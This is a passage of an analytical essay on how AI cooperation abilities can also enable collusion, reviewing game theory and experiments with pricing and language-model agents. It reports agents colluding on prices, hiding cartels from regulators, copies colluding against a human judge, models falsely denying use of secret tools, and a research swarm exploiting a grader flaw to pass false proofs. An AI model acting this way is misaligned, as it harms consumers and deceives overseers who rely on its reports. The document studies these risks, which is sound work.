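The formula assumes that players ignore the excluded party. People who care about outsiders might be less willing to collude, which would give beneficial cooperation an advantage. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway. Pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each got 40 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.75. This is above the critical value of (50 − 40)/(50 − 25) = 0.4, so selfish players could sustain cooperation.

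In one version, the students' choices affected nobody else. In the other, each defection also earned 25 for a student welfare organisation at the university, so cooperation came at its expense. In the first match, students cooperated in 23% of rounds when this hurt the organisation and 44% when it did not. Over all matches, they cooperated more when it hurt the organisation (48%) than when no outsider was affected (37%). Johnsen and Kvaløy suggest that students who at first expected little cooperation came to value a partner who cooperated despite the harm. They compare this to the bonds that form in real cartels, such as the one that doubled the world price of lysine, an animal feed additive. A member of that cartel said on tape, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

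The overall difference is significant only at the 10% level, the harm to the organisation was mild, and students may not behave like AI agents. Still, the experiment doesn't support the hope that players will stop colluding on their own, out of concern for outsiders, once they have some experience. Developers who want their agents to take outsiders into account will probably have to train them to do so.

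### Understanding others

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Dafoe and colleagues use pandemics to illustrate its benefits. Governments could all gain by sharing the cost of vaccines and disease surveillance, but countries differ in their expected harm and ability to pay, and both are hard to estimate. Governments need to understand one another well to find a division each will accept as fair enough.

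Sellers who want to keep prices high without talking to each other have a similar problem. According to the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, players who are patient enough can sustain a vast range of outcomes. Many prices may therefore be stable, and each seller has to guess which one the other has in mind. Even after they settle on a price, it may be unclear what their agreement allows. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion or a product improvement would break a tacit agreement not to cut prices. A seller that understands its rival well is more likely to guess right and less likely to start a price war over a misunderstanding.

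Theory of mind also helps agents deal with outsiders. Governments that understand a reluctant neighbour can find an offer that suits it. Sellers that understand a competition authority can work out which prices would arouse its suspicion, so theory of mind can help them hide a cartel as well as form and maintain it. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in its course that agents could also use theory of mind for manipulation and deception.

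### Communication

Agents that can talk do not have to guess, but when their interests partly conflict, talking helps only if they can judge whether a message is true. If the two towns on the lake tell each other how much sewage they release, a town that has secretly stopped treating its sewage has a reason to lie. So does a seller who reports his sales to a cartel after undercutting it.

Reliable information prevents needless punishment. Suppose each seller sees only its own price and sales, and that in some rounds there are no buyers at all. A seller who sells nothing cannot tell whether buyers stayed away or the other seller undercut it. If it never retaliates, the other can cheat and blame the lack of sales on bad luck, so it sometimes has to start a price war although nobody has cheated. In the version of this model that Ivaldi and colleagues present, collusion is possible only if

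$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2(1-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that there are no buyers. With $\mu = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.625, and if buyers stay away more than half the time, no cartel can last. If the sellers had a reliable way to tell each other whether buyers had stayed away, they would fight only after real cheating, and the threshold would fall to $1/(2-\mu) \approx 0.56$.

It also matters how detailed and recent the information is. Ivaldi and colleagues note that trade associations sometimes publish data on prices and production. Figures for individual firms make it easier to identify a cheat than industry totals do, but they are of little use if they come out long afterwards. The towns would want prompt figures for each town for the same reason. A researcher who developed a way for AI agents to exchange such data truthfully would make both agreements more stable.

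Banning messages would not be enough to prevent collusion. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in simulations that AI traders can sustain collusive profits without communicating.

### Conditional commitment

Two agents can cooperate without repeated meetings or patience if each can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. Software can do this in an unusual way, by letting each program read the other's code before it acts. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and does not care about the other town's streets. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000, because it values the other's donation too.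 But a fund that cleans its own streets while the other gives to climate charities gets 50,000, so without a binding agreement both clean streets.

Each fund can leave the decision to a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of it. If both funds submit this program, both give to the climate, and neither can gain by submitting anything else, since the other program would then defect. However, this solution fails if the code of the two programs differs at all. ϵGroundedFairBot is a more robust program. In one version, it cooperates outright with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When both funds use it, each program simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright, which takes about 100 steps on average. Every program in the chain then copies this choice, and both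 funds cooperate.

Two sellers could use the same programs to fix a price. Each would submit code that charges 5 if the rival's code is a copy and 0 if it is not. Neither could gain by submitting different code, even if the sellers met only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld write about how to achieve cooperation, but they acknowledge that people often want firms to compete and that researchers could ask many of the same questions to prevent it.

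The example also shows a possible drawback of transparency. The funds might publish their code because donors demand it or because outsiders can help find bugs, and a regulator might want sellers to publish theirs to check for collusion. But rivals could then read the code too, which makes the commitment possible. The regulator could easily spot a program that sets its price according to whether the rival's code is a copy of its own. ϵGroundedFairBot would be harder to judge, because it imitates its rival and its code need not include a high price.

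Agents can also commit themselves gradually. In game-theoretic models of disarmament, players take turns giving up some of their options, and each checks that the other has done its part before continuing. Two states might scrap nuclear warheads this way. AI agents could do the same by committing to lines of code that rule out certain actions, and two pricing agents could in principle use this procedure to rule out low prices.

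The ability to make commitments can also enable coercion, because an agent that can bind itself to a promise can often bind itself to a threat. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, an agent can sometimes gain an advantage by being the first to commit to a policy that ignores what it might learn about the other side. Several agents may then race to commit, and all of them may be worse off if their commitments are incompatible. Some researchers hope that commitments that bind all parties, such as contracts, will favour cooperation more than one-sided ones do, but the two sellers could also use a contract to collude.

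### Punishment and reputation

Agents that cannot bind themselves in advance have to rely on the threat of punishing cheats afterwards. The Cooperative AI Foundation counts strategic punishment, or sanctioning, among the dual-use abilities, since social norms could not work if nobody could enforce them. If one of the towns on the lake stops treating its sewage, the other can punish it by stopping too, just as a seller can punish a rival's price cut by cutting its own price.

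Ivaldi and colleagues name two conditions for effective retaliation. A firm that cheats must lose enough to regret it, and the other firms must have an interest in carrying out the punishment when the time comes. Returning to normal competition always meets the second condition but may be too mild to meet the first. The two petrol stations in the earlier examples each earned 81 euros a day at the high price and 50 at the normal one, and a station that undercut the high price would have earned 128 on the first day. If the punishment is a return to the normal price, the critical discount factor is (128 − 81)/(128 − 50) ≈ 0.60. If the stations could drive each other's profits to zero, the factor would be only (128 − 81)/128 ≈ 0.37.

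Real cartels have used harsher methods than ordinary competition. In the European court case *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete head to head with one particular rival's ships. Such targeted punishment costs the firms money in the short run, so they need skill in choosing when to use it and in convincing others that they will. Peacekeepers and members of an arms control treaty need this skill too.

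A reputation system lets punishment work between agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. Buyers on eBay rate sellers, so a seller who cheats one customer loses business with many others. Dafoe and colleagues compare a good reputation to collateral, because an agent can lose it by breaking its word. With such a system, a member of a large cartel who cheats another member soon faces punishment from all the rest.

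Small changes in conditions can have large effects on cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players in a social network hear about defections from their neighbours and may punish defectors, even those that did not harm them. As conditions changed gradually in the experiments, the largest group that could sustain cooperation sometimes went from all the players to none in a single step. Conitzer and Oesterheld take this as a warning that cooperation based on repeated play is brittle. It also suggests that if agents shared reputations slightly faster, a large cartel might become possible where there was none. A project's collusion externality could then be much greater than its modest technical advance would suggest.

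### Opponent shaping

Reputation and punishment change what another agent expects to gain. An agent can also influence how another agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Suppose one of the towns leaves its decisions to a program that learns by trial and error. The other town plays tit for tat: it treats its sewage in the first year, then does whatever the program did the year before. If the program always treats sewage, it gets 3 a year. If it never does, it gets 5 in the first year and 1 a year after that. If the program explores enough and gives enough weight to later payoffs, it can learn to cooperate without being told to.

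A seller could in the same way teach a rival's pricing program to keep its prices high. The seller would match every price cut at once and return to the high price as soon as the rival did. The rival's program might have no built-in tendency to collude, and its owner might not know what it had learned. Responsibility would be hard to assign, because only one of the two firms would have intended the result.

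Opponent shaping can also help one agent exploit another. A skilled shaper might teach a less capable agent to accept a poor share of the gains, or teach an AI supervisor that raising an alarm leads only to extra work. The Cooperative AI Foundation regards almost every ability to influence how others learn, behave or understand the world as dual-use. It advises particular care with these abilities as long as nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the right goals, because a system with the wrong goals would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others.

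### Reasoning about copies

Copies of the same AI system may be able to cooperate without rewards, punishments or messages. Software is easy to copy, and many people may use copies of one agent to act for them. An agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. If so, they will either both cooperate or both defect. Mutual cooperation is better for the agent, so it should cooperate.

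Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, and cooperating would be good news about the copy's choice. According to causal decision theory, it should consider only what its action would cause. Its choice does not cause the copy's, and defecting leaves it better off whatever the copy does, so on this theory it should defect.

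An evidential reasoner can cooperate with an agent that is not an exact copy of it. If $q$ is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, one of the two towns expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ from defecting, so it will cooperate if $q$ is above 5/7 (about 0.71). A seller expects $12.5q$ from charging 5 and $25(1-q)$ from undercutting, so it will charge 5 if $q$ is above 2/3. With these payoffs, sustaining the cartel takes slightly less similarity than providing the public good.

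If two sellers use the same company's pricing agent, each agent might keep its price high because it expects the other to do the same. The sellers would not have to agree on anything, and an investigator who searched for messages or threats would find none. Such reasoning could also undermine AI safety methods that, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, rely on competition between AI systems. If a developer used two copies of one model in such a method, the copies might cooperate against the human judge.

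It is less clear whether AI systems will reason this way. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that softmax Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, behaves more as causal decision theory recommends, although several other learning methods lead to evidential behaviour. They hope future work will show whether developers can build agents that cooperate with near-copies in complex situations. If that work succeeds, developers will also know how to build sellers that can collude without communicating.

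### When better prediction makes collusion harder

Being better at predicting demand can both help and hinder collusion. It helps a seller tell bad luck from cheating, as in the example where the critical discount factor fell from 0.625 to 0.56. But it also lets the seller predict when cheating would be most profitable. Suppose that demand is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below its average. If sellers cannot predict which, the critical discount factor is 0.5, because they weigh an average gain from cheating against an average future loss. If they can, the gain from cheating in a good period is 50% higher while the future loss is the same. By Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, the critical discount factor then rises to 0.6.

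O'Connor and Wilson (2019) model both effects together in *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion*, a working paper of the United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two firms sell the same product, and neither can see the other's price. In each period, either of two independent shocks may reduce demand, and if both occur, nobody buys anything. A firm that sells nothing therefore cannot tell whether both shocks occurred or the other firm undercut it. It responds with a temporary price war, then returns to the collusive price.

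O'Connor and Wilson then give both firms an AI system that perfectly predicts one of the shocks. When the system predicts that this shock will not occur, at least some customers will buy, so a firm that sells nothing can be certain that the other has cheated, and it never cooperates again. When the shock does occur, a firm that sells nothing still cannot tell whether the other has cheated, so temporary price wars continue. The firms can also charge a higher price in good periods and a lower one in bad periods, which makes collusion more profitable. But a firm that knows it is in a good period has more to gain from cheating, so collusion now has to be worthwhile in each kind of period, not just on average.

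The forecasts make collusion possible in some markets and end it in others. O'Connor and Wilson calculated the outcome for about 3.9 million combinations of assumptions, with a linear demand curve. On average, consumers' gains from trade fell by about 4% and the firms' profits rose. In the cases they examine most closely, collusion tended to break down if the predictable shock was much more likely than the unpredictable one. Good periods are then rare, so a firm that recognises one gains a lot by cheating and gives up a future of mostly bad periods.

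The finding that better prediction can end collusion depends on an assumption about prices, however. In the main model, the firms always charge the price that maximizes their joint profit in current conditions. When O'Connor and Wilson let the firms choose lower collusive prices, forecasts never ended collusion altogether in their calculations. The firms could keep the cartel going by charging a little less in good periods, which reduced the temptation to cheat. Consumers still gained in some cases, because prices were lower or because they bought more in bad periods. Agents that are good at finding stable agreements would presumably discover these lower prices.

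*Collusion by Algorithm* (2021) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion with a different model. Better forecasts help colluding firms adapt their prices to demand, but they also increase the temptation to undercut when forecast demand is high, and the overall effect can be lower prices.

Firms that share a single forecasting service may avoid this temptation. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study an algorithm that observes demand on behalf of competing firms and discloses only as much as maximises their collusive profit. The best policy is upper censorship, in which the algorithm reports the exact level of demand when it is below a threshold and otherwise reports only that it is above the threshold. The firms then never learn when demand is at its peak, which is when cheating would be most profitable. Making such an algorithm more accurate harms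 consumers whenever the same improvement would harm them under a monopoly.

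## Experiments on collusion that arises without being trained for

If forming cartels and providing public goods depend on the same abilities, AI agents may collude without being trained to. Experimenters can test agents' ability to collude by telling them to do it, or their tendency to collude by leaving the choice to them. But a funder of cooperation research mostly wants to know about transfer, meaning whether training agents to cooperate makes them better at colluding or more willing to do it. Testing for transfer requires comparing agents that had cooperation training with agents that did not.

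### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimated earnings for each price in each situation, tries different prices, and updates the table after each result. The programs could not send each other messages and nobody had told them to keep prices high, but after long training they charged more than competing sellers would. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices, much as cartel members do in the theory, and this punishment faded over several periods.

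It is less clear that such programs learn a general skill at colluding. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs for two million steps, then stopped the learning and matched programs with partners from other pairs. The study's index of collusion fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which suggests that each program had learned a strategy that happened to fit its original partner's, rather than how to collude in general. Calvano and colleagues' programs did learn to coordinate with new partners, but only after tens of thousands more periods, during which a real firm would have lost profits.

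High prices alone are also weak evidence of cooperation between sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that two pricing algorithms can be in equilibrium at high prices even though neither threatens to punish the other. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), sellers estimate demand with a flawed model and charge the price that looks best according to it. Their prices drift above the competitive level "without any punishment logic or learned threats". Buyers lose whether or not the sellers cooperate, but sellers who overcharge because of a statistical mistake have not shown that they can keep an agreement.

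Sellers' responses when one undercuts the other are more informative. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) examined these responses in sellers with limited stock and limited time to sell it, averaging the results over 100 trained pairs. The sellers raised their prices together, step by step, at the start of each selling period. When one undercut the other, both briefly competed and then returned to high prices. In the middle of the period, the seller that had cheated went back to the high price, as if to signal that it wanted to cooperate again. Near the end, it lowered its price further, apparently anticipating a price war.

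Q-learning programs can collude in financial markets too. Dou, Goldstein and Ji of the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used them as the simulated AI traders described in the previous section, which profited at the expense of other investors. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Gary Gensler raised concerns about such collusion when he chaired the United States Securities and Exchange Commission, and that he pointed to evidence that machines already cooperate in high-frequency trading. The programs in these experiments all learned from profits alone, so the experiments show a tendency to collude that comes from pursuing profit and do not test transfer.

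### Language models that set prices

Few firms would want to set prices with Q-learning, because the training is long and costly and competitors can exploit the trained algorithm. Language models need no extra training and can work in many markets. Fish and colleagues therefore repeated Calvano and colleagues' experiment with two language models. After each period, each model saw both prices and its own sales, and wrote down plans and insights to use in later periods. It was not told how demand depended on price or that its rival was a computer. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

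The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In the version of this market that *Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses, two competing firms would charge $1.47 and a monopolist $1.93. Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. One repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price would sell more units. Both led to high prices, but firms given the first set earned almost as much as a monopolist would.

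Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models kept prices high for strategic reasons. They reset a market to an earlier point and replaced a model's notes with notes from another session that advised against starting a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes, so expected retaliation was one cause of the high prices. The models also tended to retaliate against a rival's low price with several periods of low prices, each less severe than the last. The high prices persisted when demand was noisy or unequal, when the two firms used different pricing agents, and when GPT-5.2, a much newer model, replaced the original one.

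These experiments show that models can collude and tend to do so, but the tendency comes partly from the owner's instruction to maximise long-term profit. A model that keeps prices high because it finds undercutting unprofitable is following that instruction. Human managers behave similarly. Fish and colleagues cite a survey by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while less skilled ones favoured undercutting competitors and overestimated how much they would gain by it. Collusive pricing may therefore come from general competence at business, without any special talent for cooperation.

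Comparisons between models give this some support. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine model families in pricing games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 charged more than the competitive price in over 98% of rounds, while the open-source models mostly charged less. Llama-3.1 8B, one of the smallest, sold below cost for most of its runs under one set of instructions. This helped its customers but doesn't show restraint, because a firm that sells below cost goes bankrupt. Size is not decisive, though. Mistral 7B priced slightly above the competitive level in 93% of rounds under one prompt. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) also found tacit collusion with a reasoning model of only 7 billion parameters, even though the experimenters had initially led the agents to believe that prices should be near the competitive level.

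The models might also have been repeating a textbook answer about duopolies from their training data. *Shall We Team Up* (2024) argues against this, since its agents took about 200 rounds to reach the cartel price and should have gone there at once if they had recognised the exercise. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes a similar search. In a typical run, one agent opened at $5.00 and then moved between $2.50 and $2.00, while the other stayed between $1.80 and $2.00. After about 75 rounds, both settled at $1.79 to $1.80. All ten runs in that experiment reached a stable price, after 195 rounds on average. General knowledge of price wars could still have helped despite the slow convergence, and Fish and colleagues' transplanted notes suggest that how a model thinks about price wars matters.

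Two language-model firms can learn behavior that is as specific to each other as what Q-learning firms learn. In a small pilot, *Sticky Collusion* ran five markets with GPT-6-Luna for 30 periods. It counted firms as colluding once both had twice charged between $1.70 (halfway from the competitive to the monopoly price) and about $2.32 (20% above the monopoly price). Firms colluded in three markets. The pilot then continued copies of each of these markets for ten more periods under three conditions. When both firms stayed the same, prices remained in the band in all 30 periods across the three markets. When a fresh agent replaced one firm, prices were in the band in 9 of 30 periods, and when fresh agents replaced both, in 1 of 30.

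Changing partners disrupted the coordination but did not help the buyers, because the new firms opened near the highest price they were allowed to charge, which was above the monopoly price. The two markets that never met the criterion had also stayed above the monopoly price. The criterion identifies sellers that have found a profitable price together, but buyers can do worse with sellers that haven't.

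### Dividing the market

Firms can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) simulated two firms, both run by the same language model, that could each make two products. Firm A could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and firm B's costs were the reverse. In each of 50 rounds, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity of it they made. The firms could not communicate and had no information about when the game would end.

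In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of the product it could make more cheaply, and neither returned to the market it had left. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73% of its level without cooperation. It would have been 67% if each firm had acted as a profit-maximising monopolist in its own market, so buyers were almost as badly off as a complete division could have made them.

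If the firms divide the markets completely, each earns 1,800 a round, compared with about 1,444 if both compete in both markets. A firm that went back into the other's market could earn an extra 200 in that round and would cost the other 600. By the formula for the critical discount factor, the division can last if the firms value the next round at least 36% as much as the present one.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the absence of re-entry that the models implicitly understood that it would provoke retaliation. But the models might just have kept to a profitable routine, and firms naturally specialise in what they make cheaply. The models also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, which makes specialisation a less obvious choice. Still, only an experiment that forced one firm back into the other's market could show whether the other would retaliate. Many of the six models tested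 divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

A seller that keeps its price high may not recognise that it is doing anything questionable. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* tests agents that are told the tool they are offered is secret and unfair to the others. Four agents play one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. Whoever turns out to be wrong risks elimination. In Cleanup, players compete for apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. An agent is then offered a private message channel or a strategic hint to share with one partner of its choice. The agent can refuse without penalty, and the partner can refuse too.

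Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Both changed their answer when a neutral description left out the unfairness and the hostile language but kept the access private and exclusive. The table gives acceptance rates in per cent for these two models, GPT-4.1, and four newer models tested separately.

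| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hint, called unfair | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The models might have accepted the unfair tools simply because they accept whatever they are offered. To check, the experimenters offered analysis and guidance tools that were openly available to everyone. The ten models that had accepted the unfair tools accepted these at similar rates (95 to 100%), so the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for unfair advantage from a habit of accepting things in those models. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones, as one would hope. Claude Sonnet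 4.5 refused everything. Under the neutral wording, however, these two models accepted the secret tools 49 to 100% of the time and the harmless ones at most 37% of the time, so general compliance does not fully explain why they switched to accepting the secret tools.

Some of the models may also have accepted the offer because they took it as part of the game. It came from the game's designer, and a player in a bluffing game could reasonably think that anything the designer offers is allowed. When the experimenters no longer attributed the channel to the designer, acceptance fell from 100% to 52% for GPT-4.1 and from 100% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Acceptance changed little for most other models. Removing the instruction to win also affected some models. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel. Warnings about the ethics of using the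 tools reduced acceptance to between 0 and 16% among the larger models, but three of the small ones still accepted more than half the time.

In Liar's Bar, four small open models played with and without the tools they had accepted. Once partners could message each other, they challenged claims 31% of the time instead of 98% and scored 32 points a game instead of 10. They bluffed only a little more often than before, but now got away with it. Of 1,869 private messages, 80% revealed the sender's cards and 74% contained a pact not to challenge each other. The strategic hint also raised scores, but it told partners not to challenge each other, so only the message channel results show that agents can work out such a scheme for themselves. The models already had this ability without special training, and the experiment does not show where they got it.

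In a follow-up, the four newer models were asked whether they had accepted a secret tool. They almost always told the truth when the questioner could check the record. When the questioner could see only their public report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol denied it sometimes, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also usually denied having accepted fair tools, so its denials may reflect a general wariness of being evaluated more than collusion. Of 456 reports about secret tools, 72 were false, and in 65 of those the agent had kept the tool.

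### Regret as a measure of collusion

The games in that study reward players for beating each other, but many companies will deploy teams of agents that are supposed to share a goal. Collusion is harder to recognise in such teams, because two agents that talk a lot may just be working well together. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) measures collusion by what the agents do as well as what they write. In one of its environments, each agent acts for a software engineer. The agents discuss who should take which task, and then each claims one. The score rewards them for finishing important tasks cheaply and penalises two agents that claim the same task.

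The measure starts from an agent's regret, which is how much more it could have got by choosing differently while everyone else's choice stayed the same. If $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $\tilde{x}$ the choices the agents made, and $\tilde{x}_{-i}$ the choices of everyone but $i$, then

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i} r_i(x_i, \tilde{x}_{-i}) - r_i(\tilde{x}).$$

The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. Suppose Ann's and Bob's agents form a coalition and could each have gained 1 point by choosing another task, while Carla's could have gained 3 and David's 5. The average regret is 1 inside the coalition and 4 outside, so the coalition has an advantage of 3. Nakamura and colleagues also measure how far the whole team falls short of its best possible score. A coalition can gain an advantage without lowering the team's score by taking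 the most convenient tasks.

An advantage can also arise by luck, so the experimenters compared teams with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. To test whether agents tend to collude, they gave the pair no hint that it should use the channel for that purpose. To test whether agents are able to collude, they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. This is one of the few designs that separate the two. They ran it with 19 models and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

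The pairs gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models when told to look after themselves, and with 11 without that instruction. About half of the models would have shown a gain by chance if the channel had made no difference, though the paper describes most models as having a propensity to collude. On average, the channel raised the coalition's advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. It did raise the rating of the messages, by 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71). In the appendix, Nakamura and colleagues accordingly treat unprompted collusion as mainly a matter of what agents write.

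Even the effect on messages may reflect ordinary cooperation. In one unprompted exchange, an agent claims the task of copying a poster, suggests that its partner take something else, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work, as people would want a good colleague to do. On one of the rating scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and an average rise of half a point may reflect little more than additional conversation. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel. One way to separate them would be to give the pair an additional public channel and see whether the rating rises as much.

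GPT-4.1-mini showed a large advantage in the first round of tests, so the researchers ran it with 50 random starting points instead of 10. The average gain was 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. This result is exploratory because they chose the model for its high score, but it suggests that some models may act on a private channel even if the average model does not.

Agents based on Kimi-K2 planned to collude when told to, but often failed to pick the tasks that would have helped them, even when they could choose first. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Instructions that encouraged deception and manipulation gave the coalition less of an advantage than simply asking it to maximise its joint reward. Success also depended on the agents' roles. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably got what they wanted, but agents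 of individual departments often could not, however well they coordinated.

In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, larger models showed less unprompted collusion in their actions than smaller ones, whereas in the pricing games the more capable models tended to charge more. The instructions may explain the difference. The pricing agents were told to maximise their own firm's profit, which high prices increase. Nakamura and colleagues' agents were told to maximise the team's reward, and a pair of agents that colludes for its own benefit fails to do so. If more capable models are better at doing what they are told, greater capability will lead to collusion mostly where the owner's interest conflicts with that of outsiders.

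### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

Results from groups of two to six agents may not hold for groups of hundreds. Google DeepMind asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical statements, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. Clark describes the paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*. The agents could post on a public board and message each other privately, and every successful proof went into a library that all of them could read. Their instructions required genuine proofs and ruled out credit for any attempt to get round the checks.

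After 57 minutes, the group had solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The grader accepted this agent's false proofs, so they appeared in the library, where other agents saw how they worked. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get the remaining 34 problems accepted.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine used the flaw readily, and five hesitated first. Some concluded from the library that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others gave up on working honestly after seeing cheats submit false proofs of problems they were still trying to solve. Another 24 refused to cheat and protested by warning others, filing bug reports and proposing repairs. One of them declared that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers had restored integrity. The other 62 never noticed. The protests had no effect, because nobody was reading the reports and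 the agents could not remove a false proof or punish whoever had submitted it.

It is doubtful whether this was collusion. The cheats shared a method that harmed the organisers and the honest agents, but they were also competing for credit, and the hesitant ones joined in because they were losing. Their cheating resembled doping in sport more than a cartel. The experiment shows how quickly a means of cooperation can spread misconduct. The library was meant to let agents build on each other's proofs, and for 57 minutes it presumably did. But agents also used the public board and private messages to protest, and without these channels there might have been fewer whistleblowers. The researchers recommend giving agents open channels that people can audit, along with ways to dispute claims and impose graduated sanctions. The experiment had no comparison group without a library, so the library's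 contribution to the cheating is unknown.

Outside the laboratory, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated in large numbers without being asked, but that incident had no control group either.

### Whether cooperation training carries over

According to a 2026 argument, agents trained to coordinate on large coding projects will also be able to coordinate wherever else people use them, including where coordination does harm. Developers train many agents to work together on projects too large for one agent, and the training rewards teams whose members split the work sensibly, share what they find and rely on each other's reports. These skills are not specific to code, so the model will still have them if competing shops later use it to set prices, or if some copies of it have to check the work of others.

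The argument is more convincing about agents' ability to collude than about their tendency to do so. An agent that has learned to help its teammates need not treat a rival seller as a teammate. What it learns may also be tied to the partners and tasks it trained with, as it was for the Q-learning programs that failed with new partners. Language models are more flexible than these programs, but how far they extend learned cooperation to new settings is an empirical question. Researchers do not seem to have published a direct test, in which agents learn to cooperate and then enter a market alongside otherwise identical agents that had no such training, so transfer from cooperation training to collusion remains an inference.

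The closest thing to a test comes from Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025). In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, they trained two versions of GPT-4o on a small set of worked answers to economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version learned to pursue its own interest, and the other learned to balance its own interest with a principle derived from Kant, of considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then had the two versions and the original model set prices in a duopoly.

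When the instructions implicitly encouraged collusion, all three models charged more than the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price, followed by the self-interested version and then the moral version. When the instructions stressed competition, the original still charged slightly more than the competitive price, the self-interested version charged exactly that price, and the moral version charged much less. So brief training on simple games can change how a model behaves in a market, and the argument about coding depends on this kind of carry-over.

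But the training meant to make the model more moral made it collude less. This is odd, because two sellers who each ask what would happen if both acted alike should arrive at the cartel price, as long as they consider only each other. The model may have learned something broader than the formula, such as concern for customers. The original GPT-4o had also cooperated too readily in the economic games, with little regard for the payoffs, and it charged the most. That fits the worry about transfer, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the training changed how they responded to incentives as well as how much they cooperated. Lu and colleagues aimed to give models clear preferences, so an experiment on cooperative ability would need different training.

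Training for profit carries over more predictably. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) repeatedly revised the instructions of pricing agents to increase their profits. The agents' prices became more stable, and their profits became more equal and closer to the monopoly level. These changes persisted in markets with different settings. However, the agents learned to collude by colluding, which leaves open whether they could have learned it from something harmless.

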